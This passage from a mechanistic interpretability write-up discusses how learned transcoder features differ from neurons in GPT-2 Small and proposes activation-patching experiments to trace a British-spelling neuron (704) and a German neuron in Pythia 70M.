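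Harrasse and colleagues observe that the early features often represent single tokens instead of a language. A late French feature might therefore collect evidence from many separate word features, without depending on any early feature that represents French. Similarly, later layers in GPT-2 Small might get their information about British spelling directly from words like "colour" and "whilst", in which case removing neuron 704 would have little effect. The experiments Harrasse and colleagues describe change the late features, so the calculated connections are the only evidence linking them to the early ones.

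Learned features can also give a different account of a computation than neurons do. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. The model's task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that promote years greater than the starting year, whatever it is. The most influential transcoder feature instead promoted large numbers, with no clear dependence on the starting year. Another feature was active only for starting years between 06 and 14. Many such features together might perform the function of one neuron, so a path between transcoder features for British English wouldn't necessarily include anything that corresponds to neuron 704.

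### Following neuron 704

Gibson's paper leaves deeper layers to future work. In GPT-2 Small, a path could end at one of the 27 last-layer neurons that Balogh (2026) names and sorts by function in *Darkness Visible*. Ten of them mainly make wrong candidates less likely. Balogh doesn't connect any of the 27 to the dialect or subject neurons of the first layer. A connection to a named neuron might also mean little, because the neuron itself may have little influence. For example, neuron 2123 indicates when the model is uncertain about the next word, but setting it to zero changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%.

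To trace neuron 704, we could begin with pairs of texts that differ only in the spelling of a few early words and end just before a word like "behaviour". Both spellings of that word should be single tokens. This rules out "recognise", because the model can predict "ise" from the first token, "recogn", with little information about the dialect.

We would then calculate how much neuron 704 directly raises the score of "behaviour" relative to "behavior". If this direct effect accounts for the neuron's whole effect, there is no later neuron to find. Otherwise, we would rank the 33,792 later neurons by their connection to neuron 704 and keep those that are more active in the British version of each pair. We should test neuron 300 at the same time, since the two neurons' effects may partly cancel.

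The decisive step would be to change only the connection from neuron 704 to the candidate neuron. We run the model on the British text, but calculate the candidate's pre-activation using neuron 704's activation from the American text. If the candidate becomes less active and the lead of "behaviour" shrinks, the path is real. Making the opposite change in the American text should have the opposite effect. As a control, we could do the same with another first-layer neuron that has an equally strong connection to the candidate but doesn't respond to dialect.

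This would cover only the direct connection at one position. To include attention, we would replace neuron 704's activation at every position and let the change pass through the heads and alter their attention weights, while keeping all neurons between neuron 704 and the later neuron at their original values. If the effect were much larger than before, that would mean heads carry most of the signal. If no single candidate had much effect but the top 50 together did, later layers would be using dialect through a group of neurons, like the group that responds to "an".

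Working backwards might be easier in Pythia 70M, where the later neuron already has a label. The German neuron in layer 3 can receive input from 6,144 neurons in layers 0 to 2, and from the attention heads in those layers. Ranking these inputs and changing the strongest ones would show whether the neuron depends on German neurons in layer 1 or on evidence from individual words.
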